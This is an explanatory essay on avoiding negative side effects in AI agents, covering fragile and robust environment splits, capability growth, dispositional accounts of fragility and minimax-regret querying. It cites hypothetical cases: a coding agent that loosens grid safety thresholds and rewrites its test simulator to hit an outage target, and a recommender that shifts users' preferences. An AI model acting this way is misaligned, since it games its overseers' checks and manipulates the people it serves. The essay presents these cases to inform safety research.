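# Whether a fixed split between fragile and robust parts of the environment stays valid as agents grow more capable

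## What a split into fragile and robust components is

Robots and software agents sometimes make harmful changes that nobody asked for as they work. One family of methods for preventing these changes starts by splitting the agent's environment into fragile and robust components. The designer lists the parts of the environment that matter, marks those that need protection from the agent as fragile, and treats the rest as robust, meaning that the agent may use them freely. Designers usually make this split by hand before the agent acts, and any guarantee the method offers holds only if the split is correct. A split that is correct for one agent may be wrong for a more capable one.

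### A robot, a vase and a floor

Consider a household robot with the task of cleaning a floor. The usual mathematical description is a Markov decision process, a model of choice that proceeds in steps. At each step the environment is in some *state*. The agent takes an *action*, such as rolling one square forward or starting its brush. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the old state and the action, and the agent receives a number, the *reward*. A *policy* is a rule that gives the agent's action in each state. Training or planning looks for the policy π with the greatest expected total reward,

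V(π) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ·r(s₁, a₁) + γ²·r(s₂, a₂) + … ],

where sₜ and aₜ are the state and the action at step t, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

In a *factored* Markov decision process, each state is a list of values, one for each *component* of the environment. If a robot can stand on any of 20 squares, the floor can be dirty or clean, a vase can be whole or broken, and a door can be open or shut, there are four components and 20 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 160 states. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018) use this description in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, but call the components "features". Their housekeeping agent is supposed to change the floors and the kitchen sink from dirty to clean, and along the way it moves furniture, opens doors and scares the cat.

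Suppose the designer gives a reward of 1 for a clean floor and nothing else, and sets γ at 0.9. The direct route through the vase finishes at step 4 and is worth 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. The route around the vase finishes at step 6 and is worth about 0.53. The better policy therefore breaks the vase, and a robot that follows it is working as designed. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) uses a cleaning robot and a vase to show that a reward covering only one aspect of a large environment amounts to indifference about the other aspects, so even a tiny gain on the task can justify a major disruption.

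The broken vase is a *side effect*, a change to the environment that is not part of the assigned task. Authors differ on the details. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022) reserve the term "negative side effect" for effects that are both undesired and missing from the agent's own model. In their example, a robot pushes a box across a rug and dirties it because its planning model does not include dirt on the rug. A vase can also fall without the robot causing it, so other authors need a baseline for comparison. According to *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), work on side effects typically penalises departures from a baseline, often what would have happened if the agent had done nothing.

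### From bad outcomes to components

A penalty of 0.2 for breaking the vase would reverse the robot's choice, but the robot might also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and Amodei and colleagues doubted that anyone could identify and penalise every possible disruption. They compared this to the frame problem, an old difficulty in artificial intelligence about how to state efficiently everything that an action leaves unchanged. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difficulty to users, who lack the "time, patience, or foresight" to go through every relevant feature and may wrongly assume that the agent has common sense about cats and vases. Saisubramanian and colleagues consider a complete list practically impossible at design time because the settings agents work in vary too much.

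Penalising all change does not work either, because an agent that loses reward whenever the world departs from its starting state will resist natural changes and people's actions, as Amodei and colleagues pointed out. What counts as a change also depends on how the designer describes the world. A spinning fan is constant if the component is "fan switched on", but changes constantly if the component is the angle of the blades.

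The split is a compromise between listing every harmful change and forbidding all change. The designer puts a vase on the fragile side without listing the ways it can break. The designer can't put everything there, because a cleaning robot that may not alter the floor, its own position or its battery level could do nothing. Zhang and colleagues use three classes: "locked" features, which the agent must never change; "free" features, which it may change; and unknown features, which it treats as locked until the user answers a question about them.

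Current work on software agents also uses hand-drawn divisions of this kind. Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes to insure an agent's actions one by one. A contract designates the external components that count, such as ledgers, databases, messages to third parties and security permissions. An action has a side effect if, compared with doing nothing, it changes the probabilities for at least one designated component and the agent cannot freely and instantly undo the change. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, label the agent's tools instead of the components. Each tool is labelled pure, read, write or destructive, and has a list of the resources it reads and writes. In both schemes, a person decides in advance what goes on the list.

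### Delicate, manipulable and stable

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) gives the most explicit definition of a split. It divides the state of a factored Markov decision process into a robust part S and a delicate part Z. The next state depends on both parts and the action, and the reward may depend on both parts.

A component is *delicate* in their sense if it is both *subtle* and *manipulable*. It is subtle if it is hard to write down a reward for it, for any of five reasons that range from ethics to law. It is manipulable if deliberate action on it can easily cause harm. Here, an agent acts deliberately on a component if it influences that component and has an incentive to do so, because changing the component would raise the agent's reward. This definition doesn't depend on any view about what goes on inside the agent.

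Their recurring example is a system that recommends articles and earns reward for clicks. Users' reading preferences are subtle, since few people would want to specify which preferences are the right ones. They are also manipulable, because the system can earn more clicks by making users' tastes more predictable. Leaving preferences out of the reward does not remove the incentive to shift them, because clicks depend on preferences.

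Separately, a component is *stable* if an agent with no incentive to influence it is unlikely to harm it, though the agent may affect it by accident. Farquhar and colleagues compare a component that is both manipulable and stable to a puzzle box. The right pressure on the right spots opens the box easily, but it stays shut if someone fumbles with it at random or even uses it as a mallet. They draw a parallel with computer security, where a safe system withstands ordinary behaviour and a secure one withstands an attacker. Making users type out a full command before a program deletes a code repository makes the program safer, because few people would type such a command by mistake, but no more secure. Requiring a secret password would improve both safety and security.

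The stability condition matters because their method, which trains an agent on a path-specific objective, only removes the incentive to use delicate components. The agent may still affect them, and whether that is harmless depends on the environment. In the original paper, stability is an assumption about the environment, and no training method makes it true. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) blurs this by presenting stability as a step in removing the incentive.

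This assumption is also hard to check. One example of ordinary behaviour with a bad result proves that a component is unstable, but no number of harmless trials proves that it is stable. Anything that can be manipulated is unstable under the behaviour a manipulator would choose, so Farquhar and colleagues describe stability as empirical and a matter of degree. They suggest that political preferences may be stable because these preferences already withstand competing pressures.

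*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives a more recent example, an imagined coding agent that maintains a power company's software. If the agent acts at random, it will probably do little damage, because getting a code change accepted takes skill. If it competently pursues a low outage count, it can loosen the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns and then alter the simulator that tests its code. The grid, like the puzzle box, is stable and manipulable.

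### Three meanings of "robust"

The word "robust" is harder to interpret than "delicate" because calling a component robust can mean at least three different things. In the scheme of Farquhar and colleagues, the robust part is in effect whatever the designer has not classed as delicate. A delicate component must be both subtle and manipulable, so a component that lacks either property can count as robust, and some robust components are therefore very easy to damage. They also define a stable component as one that is robust against unmotivated action, so a delicate component should be robust in that narrower sense.

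One claim is that the component is *out of reach*, meaning that the probabilities of its later values are the same whichever policy the agent follows. A robot in a locked room, for example, cannot affect a vase in the next room. Being out of reach is easy to confuse with the agent having no reason to disturb the component. Zhang and colleagues show a floor plan with a door and a box that no optimal policy would ever disturb, whatever the user permits. The robot could open that door but gains nothing by doing so, and a different task could give it a reason to.

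A component may instead be *resilient*. The agent can disturb it, but it returns to the course it would have taken anyway, as a carpet does after someone walks on it. Such a claim always depends on how large the disturbance is, how often it comes and how long recovery may take. It also matters who repairs the change. A carpet springs back by itself, whereas Chen's definition requires that the agent be able to undo the change alone, within time and cost limits that the contract sets. Kovalenko and Redchych classify a tool as a "write" rather than "destructive" if someone can correct the change later.

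The remaining claim is that a change to the component is *acceptable*, meaning that nobody minds if the agent alters it, perhaps permanently. Amodei and colleagues wrote that "if everyone likes a side effect, there's no need to avoid it." The free features of Zhang and colleagues fit this claim because they are the features the user does not mind the agent changing. User loyalty to the service, one of the robust components in the recommender experiment of Farquhar and colleagues, also fits. The system changes loyalty all the time, and they leave it unprotected because they see nothing wrong with earning loyalty through good recommendations. A change can also be acceptable if the system is charged for it. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of the bandwidth that recommendations consume, for which a designer may know exactly what to charge.

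People differ in which side effects they find acceptable. Saisubramanian and colleagues therefore include a tolerance parameter for each user in their formal definition of the penalty. They note that someone might accept a little dirt on the rug if avoiding it made the job take ten times as long. OpenAI's rules for its models have moved in a similar direction. In the Model Spec that OpenAI (2025) published in October of that year, minimising side effects such as sent emails, deleted files and expanded permissions was a rule that users could not override. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the October 2026 version makes it a default that users can override.

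These claims fail for different reasons. New equipment can let an agent reach a component without changing anyone's opinion of it, and a change that one family accepts may be unacceptable to the next family in the house. If a designer labels a component only as "robust", the label doesn't show which claim it rests on or what would make it wrong.

### Three ways for an agent to become more capable

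"More capable" can also mean several things. Suppose the designer has moved the vase to a high shelf and now lists it as robust because the robot works at floor level.

The robot may gain *more actions*. With an arm, for example, it can lift the vase down. Amodei and colleagues make the same comparison between an agent locked in a small room and one with the key, which can soon affect the world outside. A software agent gains actions when it gets a new tool or permission, and some agents can acquire these themselves.

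The agent may get *better at planning* with the actions it already has. The floor-level robot could always have pushed a chair against the shelf hard enough to shake the vase off, and a better planner finds that sequence when it earns reward. The designer mistook a weak planner's failure to dislodge the vase for a physical limit. The coding agent on the energy grid is a similar case, since its random and competent versions have the same permissions.

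Or the robot may acquire *a more detailed model of the world*. It might learn that its brush, at a certain speed, makes the shelf vibrate. A more detailed model can help. The robot in the example of Saisubramanian and colleagues dirtied the rug because its model was too coarse, and a finer one would let it steer around the rug if it had a reason to. But a finer model may also contain variables that are missing from the designer's list, and the split does not classify those as fragile or robust. Zhang and colleagues rule out this possibility by assuming that the agent knows the complete model from the start. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that in real settings it is unclear how to divide the world into variables at all.

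In practice the three often grow together, but experimenters can vary them one at a time. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022), for example, separately varied the size of an agent's network, its training time, the precision of its actions and the quality of its observations. The distinction matters for a split because reach, as used here, depends on which policies are available to the agent, not on which ones it is able to find. An arm extends the robot's reach, whereas better planning makes the robot more likely to use the reach it already has.

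A split works when an agent that respects the protection on the fragile components and uses the robust ones freely causes none of the harm the designer drew the split to prevent. The question for any given split is then which combinations of available actions, planning ability and world model it works for.

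## Conceptual arguments on whether fragility is a physical fact or depends on values

A designer who marks a vase as fragile may be describing the porcelain or what the vase's owners value. If fragility is a physical property, the designer can measure which things are fragile and which are robust, and the split stays correct until something physical changes. If fragility depends on values, two houses with identical furniture may need different splits, and a split can become wrong because the residents have changed their minds.

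### Physical criteria

People with opposite tastes agree about which things break. A vase dropped from a height of one metre will shatter whether its owner treasures it or finds it hideous. A designer could use a criterion built on facts like this without asking what anyone cares about. *Low impact*, an entry on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, describes the hope behind such a criterion. Having few side effects might be a simple idea that an agent could learn from a manageable amount of training, while a list of important variables and bad changes would be long and complicated. The entry adds that relying on such a list is especially risky if the agent gains the ability to affect new things, which a general criterion would cover without being updated.

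A defender of the physical view can also admit that physical change and harm are different things. Avoiding irreversible changes is sensible even if the designer knows nothing about the residents' values, because nobody can correct such a change if it turns out to be a mistake. This is probably the best argument for the view, since it uses physical facts only as a guide to caution.

Two side effects make a useful test for any physical criterion of fragility. A robot taking out the rubbish steps on a dead twig and snaps it. The damage is permanent, but nobody minds. The same robot then bolts the bathroom door from the outside while a resident is inside, and unbolts it in the morning. The bolt is back where it started, but the resident has spent the night on the bathroom floor.

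Irreversibility is the obvious physical criterion for fragility, but applying it still requires a judgment about which changes matter. Under this criterion, a component is fragile if the agent can move it to a value from which no available policy can return it. That makes the twig fragile and the bolt robust, which is the wrong way round. A defender could reply that the resident can't get the lost night back. But an hour in which a chair stood slightly too far to the left can't be recovered either, so if lost time counts, every change is irreversible. To distinguish fragile components from robust ones, someone has to decide that the resident's night counts and the chair's hour doesn't. Arbital makes a similar point about causal influence, noting that even the twitch of a thumb moves atoms whose gravity will eventually have some minute effect on the other side of the galaxy, so no action leaves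 any particle unaffected.

Another candidate is return to equilibrium. In the simplest model, a disturbed component drifts back to its resting value x* according to

x(t) − x* = (x(0) − x*)·e^(−t/τ),

where τ is the recovery time. A component is robust if τ is short and the component returns even after a large push. This fits a carpet well. It still puts the twig on the fragile side, since a snapped twig stays snapped, and it passes the night in the bathroom, because the household is back to its routine by lunchtime. A broken arm also heals in a matter of weeks, and nobody would list arms as robust. Nor does an equilibrium have to be worth keeping. As *Community Resilience to Climate Change*, a collection on theory and practice, points out, a polluted lake can be highly resilient and still undesirable. An agent that cleaned the lake for good would, on this criterion, have caused the same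 kind of lasting disturbance as the people who polluted it.

The third candidate protects slow variables but not fast ones, because the fast ones will soon change anyway. It fails the same test, since it would protect the twig, which would have lain unchanged for months, but not the bolt, which moves several times a day. It would also leave out some of the variables people care about most, such as the oxygen in their blood, because they are fast. Ecologists still have good reason to watch slow variables. Algae in a lake come and go within weeks, but phosphorus can build up in the mud for decades until the water turns murky and stays murky. One measure of resilience in *Community Resilience to Climate Change* is the distance between a slow variable's current value and its critical value, which can give a warning before the damage happens.

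All three criteria measure how long a change lasts, which doesn't determine whether the change is harmful. Duration is still relevant because a lasting harm is usually worse than a brief one, and a designer with no other information would do better with these criteria than with none.

### Where values come in

According to Arbital, human values enter at two points. The first is the choice of variables. People divide the universe into variables and want some of them left alone, and which ones matter, and where each begins and ends, depends on human values in complicated ways. The second is the line between an "okay" change and a "bad" one. Suppose someone tells an agent to paint all cars pink. The owners will gasp when they see their cars, which is fine. If the paint contains tiny self-copying machines, they may keep multiplying and consume some bystanders. Both effects follow from completing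 the task, so that doesn't distinguish them. Physical size doesn't distinguish okay changes from bad ones either. A cure for cancer would cut hospital incomes and raise the world's population, and people would accept both changes.

The entry tries to draw this line without values by suggesting that an agent could perhaps treat the typical consequences of a task as allowed. For example, nearly every way of painting a car pink leads to the owner noticing, while very few lead to runaway machines. This rule fails when an agent shuts down a nuclear plant, because the agent should prevent a release of radioactivity even if some release is typical of shutdowns. The entry leaves open whether a better version exists.

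Farquhar and colleagues reach a similar view from their own definition. They call the choice of what is delicate a "complicated ethical decision" and list it among the obstacles to using their method. They give five reasons why a component may be subtle, meaning hard to write a reward for, and some of these reasons depend on physics more than others.

The most physical reason to call a component fragile is that a reward may be *unenforceable*. If the component is the hardware that computes the agent's reward, the agent may also remove the penalty for altering it by altering it. Whether the agent can do this depends on wiring and permissions. An engineer could remove the problem by moving the hardware out of the agent's reach, without changing anyone's values.

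A component is *not ordered* if its possible values have no clear ethical ranking, or if it would be wrong to write a ranking down. Users' political views are the main example, and they qualify for plainly normative reasons. Farquhar and colleagues could not score the results of a simulated recommender system against a correct reward because they did not know what good treatment of user preferences would look like. A component is *vague* if a ranking exists but nobody should trust the designers to describe it. The ranking is normative, but the obstacle is human ability, so better methods of learning what people want could take the component out of the subtle class without changing the component itself.

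In the *illegal* case, designers could write and enforce a reward, but the law forbids it. For example, deliberately influencing the market price of an asset may count as market manipulation. This reason is also normative, but it rests on a country's statutes instead of anyone's private ethics, and a legislature can change it. The *structural* case is a choice about roles. Designers may decide that an agent should ignore its own performance score because another agent relies on that score, much as judges may have to apply the law regardless of the political consequences.

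So one of the five reasons is mainly physical. A delicate component must also be manipulable. That condition is also mixed, because it covers both how easily an action causes a change in the component and whether the change is harmful, which depends on values.

However, values alone don't determine what counts as fragile. A family may love the mountain behind their house as much as the vase in the hall, but a cleaning robot needs a rule only about the vase, because it can't destroy the mountain.

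### Fragility in the philosophy of dispositions

Philosophers have studied the physical side of the question closely, with fragility as their standard example of a *disposition*, a property that concerns what a thing would do under certain conditions. The simplest account is the *conditional analysis*:

x is disposed to give response r to stimulus s if and only if x would give r if it underwent s.

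A vase is fragile, on this account, if it would break when something struck it. Nobody's values appear in the definition.

Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, accepts the philosopher C. B. Martin's refutation of the view that a thing is fragile if and only if it would break when struck. In Lewis's version, a sorcerer protects a fragile glass. If anything strikes it, he will instantly cast a spell that toughens it, so it would not break. Lewis still counts the glass as fragile because it is an exact duplicate of other fragile glasses from the same production line. He calls a disposition *finkish* if it would vanish when put to the test. He notes that a fast circuit breaker does much the same to a live wire without magic.

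The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) describes two related counterexamples. Packing material can *mask* a glass's fragility by stopping a blow from breaking it, though the glass is as brittle as before. A *mimicker* makes something that lacks a disposition respond as if it had it. In Lewis's example, a polystyrene dish makes a distinctive sound when struck, and a man who hates polystyrene hears it, comes over and tears the dish apart.

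On Lewis's repaired analysis, an object is disposed to give response r to stimulus s if it has some intrinsic property B such that, if it underwent s and kept B for long enough, s and B together would cause r. (The full version also requires that B be the whole of the object's own contribution to the cause.) The sorcerer's glass now counts as fragile, because it would break if struck while it kept its present structure. The packed glass remains a problem, according to the encyclopedia, because it keeps its structure and still survives the blow. Some philosophers defend the simple analysis by including the conditions in the disposition. They hold that the packed glass is disposed to break when struck without packing, but not when struck while packed.

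The counterexamples show how test results can mislead someone drawing a split. A component may have survived every test because of something outside it, such as a watchful employee, a circuit breaker or a layer of packing. The tests then show that the component and its protector are robust together, and that result may not hold for an agent that can get past the protector. Mimickers raise the opposite worry, that something outside a component may make it break. Lewis was unsure whether to call the dish fragile, but the distinction doesn't matter to a designer who wants the dish whole, because it breaks either way. Lewis compares the case to HIV, which people call lethal even though it kills by weakening the body's defences against other infections.

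Testing is also limited because an object can break in many ways. Vetter (2013), in *Multi-track dispositions*, argues that no single conditional captures fragility. A glass may break under a spoon, on the floor, at a soprano's high note or under steady pressure, and an old wooden chair may split when moved into a warmer room. A definition that names one stimulus misses the other breakages, while one that groups them all as "stress" is false of many fragile things, since a vase can survive a change of temperature that would split the chair. A "robust" label based on a drop test therefore applies only to drops.

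### Degrees, context and surroundings

Fragility also comes in degrees, whereas a conditional is simply true or false. Manley and Wasserman (2008), in *On linking dispositions and conditionals*, treat this as one of several problems for conditional analyses. Vetter, in *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?*, describes another of their examples, a very sturdy concrete block with one weak spot. If the block falls on a particular corner at exactly the right angle and with the right force, a chain reaction breaks it, but nobody would call it fragile. Manley and Wasserman propose that an object is disposed to respond in a certain way if it would do so in a *suitable proportion* of the cases in which the stimulus occurs. On this account, one object is more fragile than another if it would break in a larger proportion of cases.

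The suitable proportion of cases depends on context. Vetter observes that something may count as fragile in aeronautics but not in ordinary life. On this account, two people who need different margins of safety can agree about every case in which a thing breaks and still disagree about whether it is fragile. Values therefore affect even the everyday use of "fragile", but only by setting a threshold on a physical scale. The scale is also problematic because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is very hard to say what a proportion of cases means when there are infinitely many cases and some should count for more than others.

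For an artificial agent there is a natural way to assign the weights, namely the agent's own behaviour. Let c stand for a way of dropping the block, π(c) for the probability that the agent drops it that way, and b(c) for the probability that it then breaks. The chance that one drop by this agent breaks the block is

P(break) = Σ π(c)·b(c), summed over all c.

Suppose one random drop in a million hits the weak spot correctly. An agent that drops the block at random 100 times has about one chance in 10,000 of breaking it. An agent that knows the weak spot and earns reward for breaking the block needs only one drop. The concrete and the function b(c) are the same in both cases, and only π differs. As with the puzzle box, no single fragility figure could serve both agents, because the formula depends on π.

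If so, the fragility that matters for a split seems to depend on something outside the component. Philosophers disagree about whether dispositions can work that way. *Against Extrinsic Dispositions* (Park, 2017) reports that Lewis and others hold that all dispositions are intrinsic, while Jennifer McKitrick argued in 2003 that some are extrinsic, so that two perfect duplicates could differ in them. For example, a key that can open a certain door loses that power if someone changes the lock, although nothing has happened to the key. Lewis, in contrast, describes Willie, a weakling and a pacifist with a very big and much less peaceful brother, so anyone who bothers Willie will regret it. Lewis wants to say that the protective disposition belongs to the brother. Park also rejects McKitrick's definition, partly because it seems that an object would keep its dispositions in a world that contained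 nothing else.

A designer can leave this dispute unsettled. If Lewis and Park are right, the vase's fragility is intrinsic and stays the same when the robot gets an arm. But the split has to record what could happen to this vase, on this shelf, with this robot in the house, which is not fragility in their sense. McKitrick would be willing to call that a disposition of the vase, while Lewis would presumably call it a fact about the vase, the shelf and the robot together. On either description, it is physical and can change even if the vase does not.

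### Resilience of what to what

Ecologists ran into the same problem with the word "resilience". In *From Metaphor to Measurement: Resilience of What to What?*, Carpenter, Walker and colleagues (2001) define resilience as the amount of disturbance a system of people and nature can tolerate before it moves into a different region of its possible states, where different processes control it. They note that people also use the word as a metaphor connected with sustainability, and that researchers had paid little attention to measuring it in the field.

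Fragility can be measured only after someone specifies which feature should persist and which disturbance it faces. The choice of feature reflects an interest, since a fishing village and a water company may want different features of the same lake to persist. For a split between fragile and robust parts of the environment, the disturbance is an agent with certain tools and skills. Once both are specified, whether the feature would persist is a matter of fact, even if the answer isn't what the person asking hoped for.

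### Evidence of values in the state of the world

A practical drawback of the value view is that somebody has to state the values. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah and colleagues (2019) argue that an agent can infer some of them from the current state of its environment, because people have usually been acting there and arranging it to suit themselves long before a robot arrives. If an intact vase stands where a careless person would have knocked it over by now, the residents have probably been avoiding it on purpose.

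The agent uses Bayes' rule to infer what the residents value, giving more weight to values that make the present state more likely. Suppose a household that doesn't care about the vase has a 2% chance of breaking it each day, and a household that does care has a 0.1% chance. The probability that the vase is still whole after 100 days is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 0.13, in the careless household and 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 0.90, in the careful one. If the agent first thought the two kinds of household equally likely, it should now be about 87% confident that the residents care about the vase.

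This partly supports both sides. It ties the split to what people value, as the value view requires, but its evidence is the physical arrangement of a room. The inference depends on the residents having had the chance to break the vase. If it had stood in a sealed case all that time, it would have survived in both households, and its survival would not be evidence of what either one wanted. The same holds for anything that people have never been able to disturb, so an agent that can affect more than the residents could will find the least evidence about the components that only it can affect. Neglect can also mislead the agent. Cobwebs behind a wardrobe may have lasted for years because nobody bothered to move the wardrobe, and an agent that underestimates the effort of moving it will conclude that the family wants to keep the cobwebs.

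### A combined answer and its critics

These arguments suggest a division of labour. How likely a given agent is to bring about a given change is a physical question, and the answer is relative to the agent. Whether the change is a harm depends on values. For an agent with policy π, the expected harm can be written as

H(π) = Σ [P_π(s) − P₀(s)]·h(s), summed over all states s,

where P_π(s) is the probability of state s if the agent follows π, P₀(s) is its probability if the agent does nothing, and h(s) is how bad the state is. Physics fixes both probabilities, and people's values fix h.

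The formula handles the earlier cases well. The robot is certain to snap the twig, but h is zero. The robot has no effect on the mountain, so the family's love for the mountain adds nothing to the sum. Bolting the bathroom door is harmless if the bathroom is empty, so the harm depends on both the bolt and the resident's position. h therefore takes a whole state rather than a single component. A split that labels components one at a time can only approximate h, and does so poorly where two changes are harmless separately but harmful together.

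Other cases are harder to fit into this division. If an agent changes what people prefer, it changes the standard for judging the change, and the formula doesn't determine whether to use the old preferences or the new ones. Market manipulation is difficult because the same price movement may be lawful when it results from ordinary trading and unlawful when a trader meant to cause it, so h would have to depend on how a state came about and why. h may also have no settled value for states that nobody has had to consider, and a more capable agent is more likely to produce such states.

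A defender of the physical view could answer that h is physical too, because what people value is a fact about their brains and behaviour. Even if so, it is a fact about the residents, so two houses with identical vases and identical robots could still need different splits, and measuring the vases would not show which house needed which. The defender has a better argument from caution, which is that designers rarely know h, so they should keep changes small and reversible and ask about the rest. Arbital's fallback proposal works this way. A physical measure of impact would report every large effect of a plan to human operators, who would decide which effects to allow. This is sensible, but the entry requires the measure to catch every effect that is large "in an intuitive sense". Altering one digit in a medical record is a tiny physical change that people would count as large because of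 what it might do to the patient.

A defender of the value view could also object that the probabilities aren't purely physical, because someone chose the state variables, the baseline of doing nothing and the agents worth worrying about with human interests in mind. This is correct, so no split is free of values, but those choices only determine which question the designer asks. Two designers who agree on the shelf, the robot and the vase can still wrongly predict whether the robot will knock the vase down, and changing how much they care about the vase would not correct the prediction.

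## Formal guarantees that forbid changes to listed components

A split can support a mathematical guarantee if the user makes the value judgements and the agent works out the physical consequences of its plans. In Zhang and colleagues' approach, the user decides which features of the environment the agent may change, and the agent computes the best policy that leaves all the others unchanged.

### Unknown features count as locked

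The user regards every feature as either free or locked, so only the agent has unknown features. Zhang and colleagues allow the agent's lists of free and locked features to be incomplete but not wrong, so any feature the agent lists as free is also free in the user's view.

Because unknown features count as locked, a policy is safe if it never enters a state where a locked or unknown feature differs from its initial value. It is *safely optimal* if no other safe policy earns more reward. No amount of reward can outweigh a violation. If a door is a locked feature, a robot that opens it and shuts it again still breaks the rule, because the door was open in between. A safely optimal policy may still be poor, since the user might have allowed a much shorter route if the agent had asked.

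### The linear program

The agent finds this policy with a linear program, which chooses a set of numbers to make a weighted sum as large as possible while satisfying linear constraints. Here the numbers are *occupancy measures*. x(s, a) is the expected number of times the agent takes action a in state s, with later visits counting for less. If γ is 0.9 and the agent is certain to enter a state at step 3 and never return, the occupancies for that state add up to 0.9³, or about 0.73. The program is

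maximise Σ x(s, a)·r(s, a), summed over all states and actions,

subject to

Σ x(s′, a′) = start(s′) + γ·Σ x(s, a)·T(s′ | s, a), for every state s′,

x(s, a) = 0, for every action a and every state s in which a locked or unknown feature has changed.

The program maximises the expected total reward, written in terms of visits. The first constraint ensures that the agent is in a state only as often as it starts or arrives there. The left side adds up the visits to s′ over all actions a′. On the right, start(s′) is 1 for the initial state and 0 for any other, and T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to s′. Without this constraint, the program could assign a million visits to the most rewarding state.

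The other constraint is the entire safety rule. Occupancies can't be negative, so an expected count of zero means the agent has no chance of entering the state. This is demanding when actions can have random outcomes. A route that gives a robot a one-in-a-million chance of slipping and hitting a locked vase breaks the constraint, so the program rejects it. Zhang and colleagues mostly avoid the problem by using examples in which every action has only one possible outcome.

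Solving the program exactly is practical only for small environments. Even a 6 × 6 grid with ten carpets and a switch has, in principle, 36 × 2¹⁰ × 2 = 73,728 states. Approximate methods can handle larger problems, but they may lose the guarantee of safety, optimality or both.

### The carpet, the boxes and the doors

In the main example, a robot in the corner of a building has to turn off a switch as quickly as it safely can. Door 1 is open, doors 2 and 3 are shut, and the carpet is clean. The task implies that the robot may change its own position and the switch. The carpet, the three doors and the three boxes are unknown features.

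The quickest route crosses the carpet and dirties it. The other three go through door 1 and end by opening door 2. From fastest to slowest, they involve pushing box 1 aside, pushing box 2 aside, and walking around all the boxes. The user knows whether the boxes hold anything breakable, but the robot doesn't. Before asking, the robot has no safe route to the switch, because each of these routes changes an unknown feature.

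| The user's answers | Best route that remains |
|---|---|
| The carpet is free | Cross the carpet |
| The carpet is locked, door 2 and box 1 are free | Push box 1 aside and open door 2 |
| The carpet and box 1 are locked, door 2 and box 2 are free | Push box 2 aside and open door 2 |
| The carpet and both boxes are locked, door 2 is free | Walk around the boxes and open door 2 |
| The carpet and door 2 are locked | None |

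Door 2 matters more than either box because locking it rules out three routes, while locking a box rules out only the route that moves it. The robot can reach the switch safely in 12 of the 16 possible combinations of answers about these four features.

Box 3 and door 3 are missing from the table because no answer about them would change the robot's plan. With seven unknown features, the robot could discover this by planning for all 2⁷ = 128 combinations of locked and free features, but Zhang and colleagues give a shorter procedure. The robot first plans as if every unknown feature were free. The best route crosses the carpet, so the carpet goes on a list of features to ask about. The robot then locks the carpet and plans again, which adds box 1 and door 2 to the list. Locking the carpet and box 1 adds box 2. The robot repeats this with other combinations of listed features until it has covered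 them all and the list has stopped growing.

The procedure can skip many of these combinations. If the best plan with the carpet locked doesn't touch box 2, then locking box 2 as well can't change the plan. In this example, the robot makes only five plans instead of 16. Zhang and colleagues prove that the procedure finds every feature worth asking about, but in the worst case its running time still grows exponentially with the number of such features.

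### Choosing what to ask

Asking about every relevant feature would tire the user, so the robot may interrupt only once, with a question about at most k features. It has to choose the question before it knows the answer. Let u(q, C) be the value of the robot's best safe policy after it asks about the features in q, when C is the set of features the user would really permit. The *maximum regret* of q is

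MR(q) = max [u(q′, C) − u(q, C)], over every alternative question q′ and every set C.

This is the most the robot could lose by asking q instead of a better question. The minimax-regret question minimizes this maximum loss. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan, 2012) uses the same criterion to ask users about rewards instead of permissions.

Suppose the user has already locked the carpet and freed door 2, so the robot can walk around the boxes in 14 steps. Pushing box 1 aside would take 10 steps, and pushing box 2 aside would take 11. The robot may ask about one more feature. If it asks about box 1, the worst case is that box 1 is locked and box 2 would have been free, so it walks 14 steps instead of 11 and its regret is 3. If it asks about box 2, the worst case is that box 2 is locked and box 1 would have been free, so its regret is 4. The robot should therefore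 ask about box 1, which has the smaller worst-case regret.

Asking about the features on the best route does not always minimize the maximum regret. In an example adapted from the slides of Zhang and colleagues, the best route crosses carpets A and B at no cost, and going around B costs 1. Another route crosses carpet C and costs 10, and a route with no carpets costs 20. The robot may ask about two carpets. A greedy method asks about A and B. If A is locked, the robot must take the route that costs 20, although crossing C might have been allowed, so the maximum regret is 10. Asking about A and C has a maximum regret of 1, the cost of going around B.

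Zhang and colleagues tested their algorithm in 1,500 trials on a 6 × 6 grid with ten randomly placed carpets. Crossing a carpet carried no penalty, and each bare square carried a random penalty between 0 and 1. The left column and top row never had carpets, so a safe route always existed. The algorithm and exhaustive search both found a minimax-regret question every time, but exhaustive search became so slow that they show its running times only for questions about one, two or three carpets. An existing greedy method was faster but sometimes chose worse questions. The gap was widest when the robot could ask about four of ten relevant carpets. When it could ask about nearly all of them, even random questions did well.

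These trials measured how good the questions were. They could not have revealed a safety failure, because the robot planned with an exact model of the grid and the linear program ruled out every forbidden state in advance. For the same reason, a crude shortcut in choosing questions may waste the user's time but can't make the robot's final policy unsafe.

### When no safe plan is known

The regret method improves on a safe policy the robot already has, whereas Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020), in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, consider a robot that has none. Standing still would satisfy the safety rule, so they add a constraint that the robot must reach its goal with at least a minimum occupancy. The robot knows how likely each feature is to be free and asks about one feature at a time. It aims to find a safe policy, or prove that none exists, with as few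 questions as possible on average.

In one of their examples, both routes to a switch change feature 1. The upper route also changes feature 2, and the lower route also changes feature 3. Feature 1 has a 50% chance of being free to change, and the others have a 60% chance each. Starting with feature 1 takes 1.7 questions on average, because half the time the answer is no and the robot can stop at once. Starting with feature 2 or 3, which are more likely to be free, takes 2.24.

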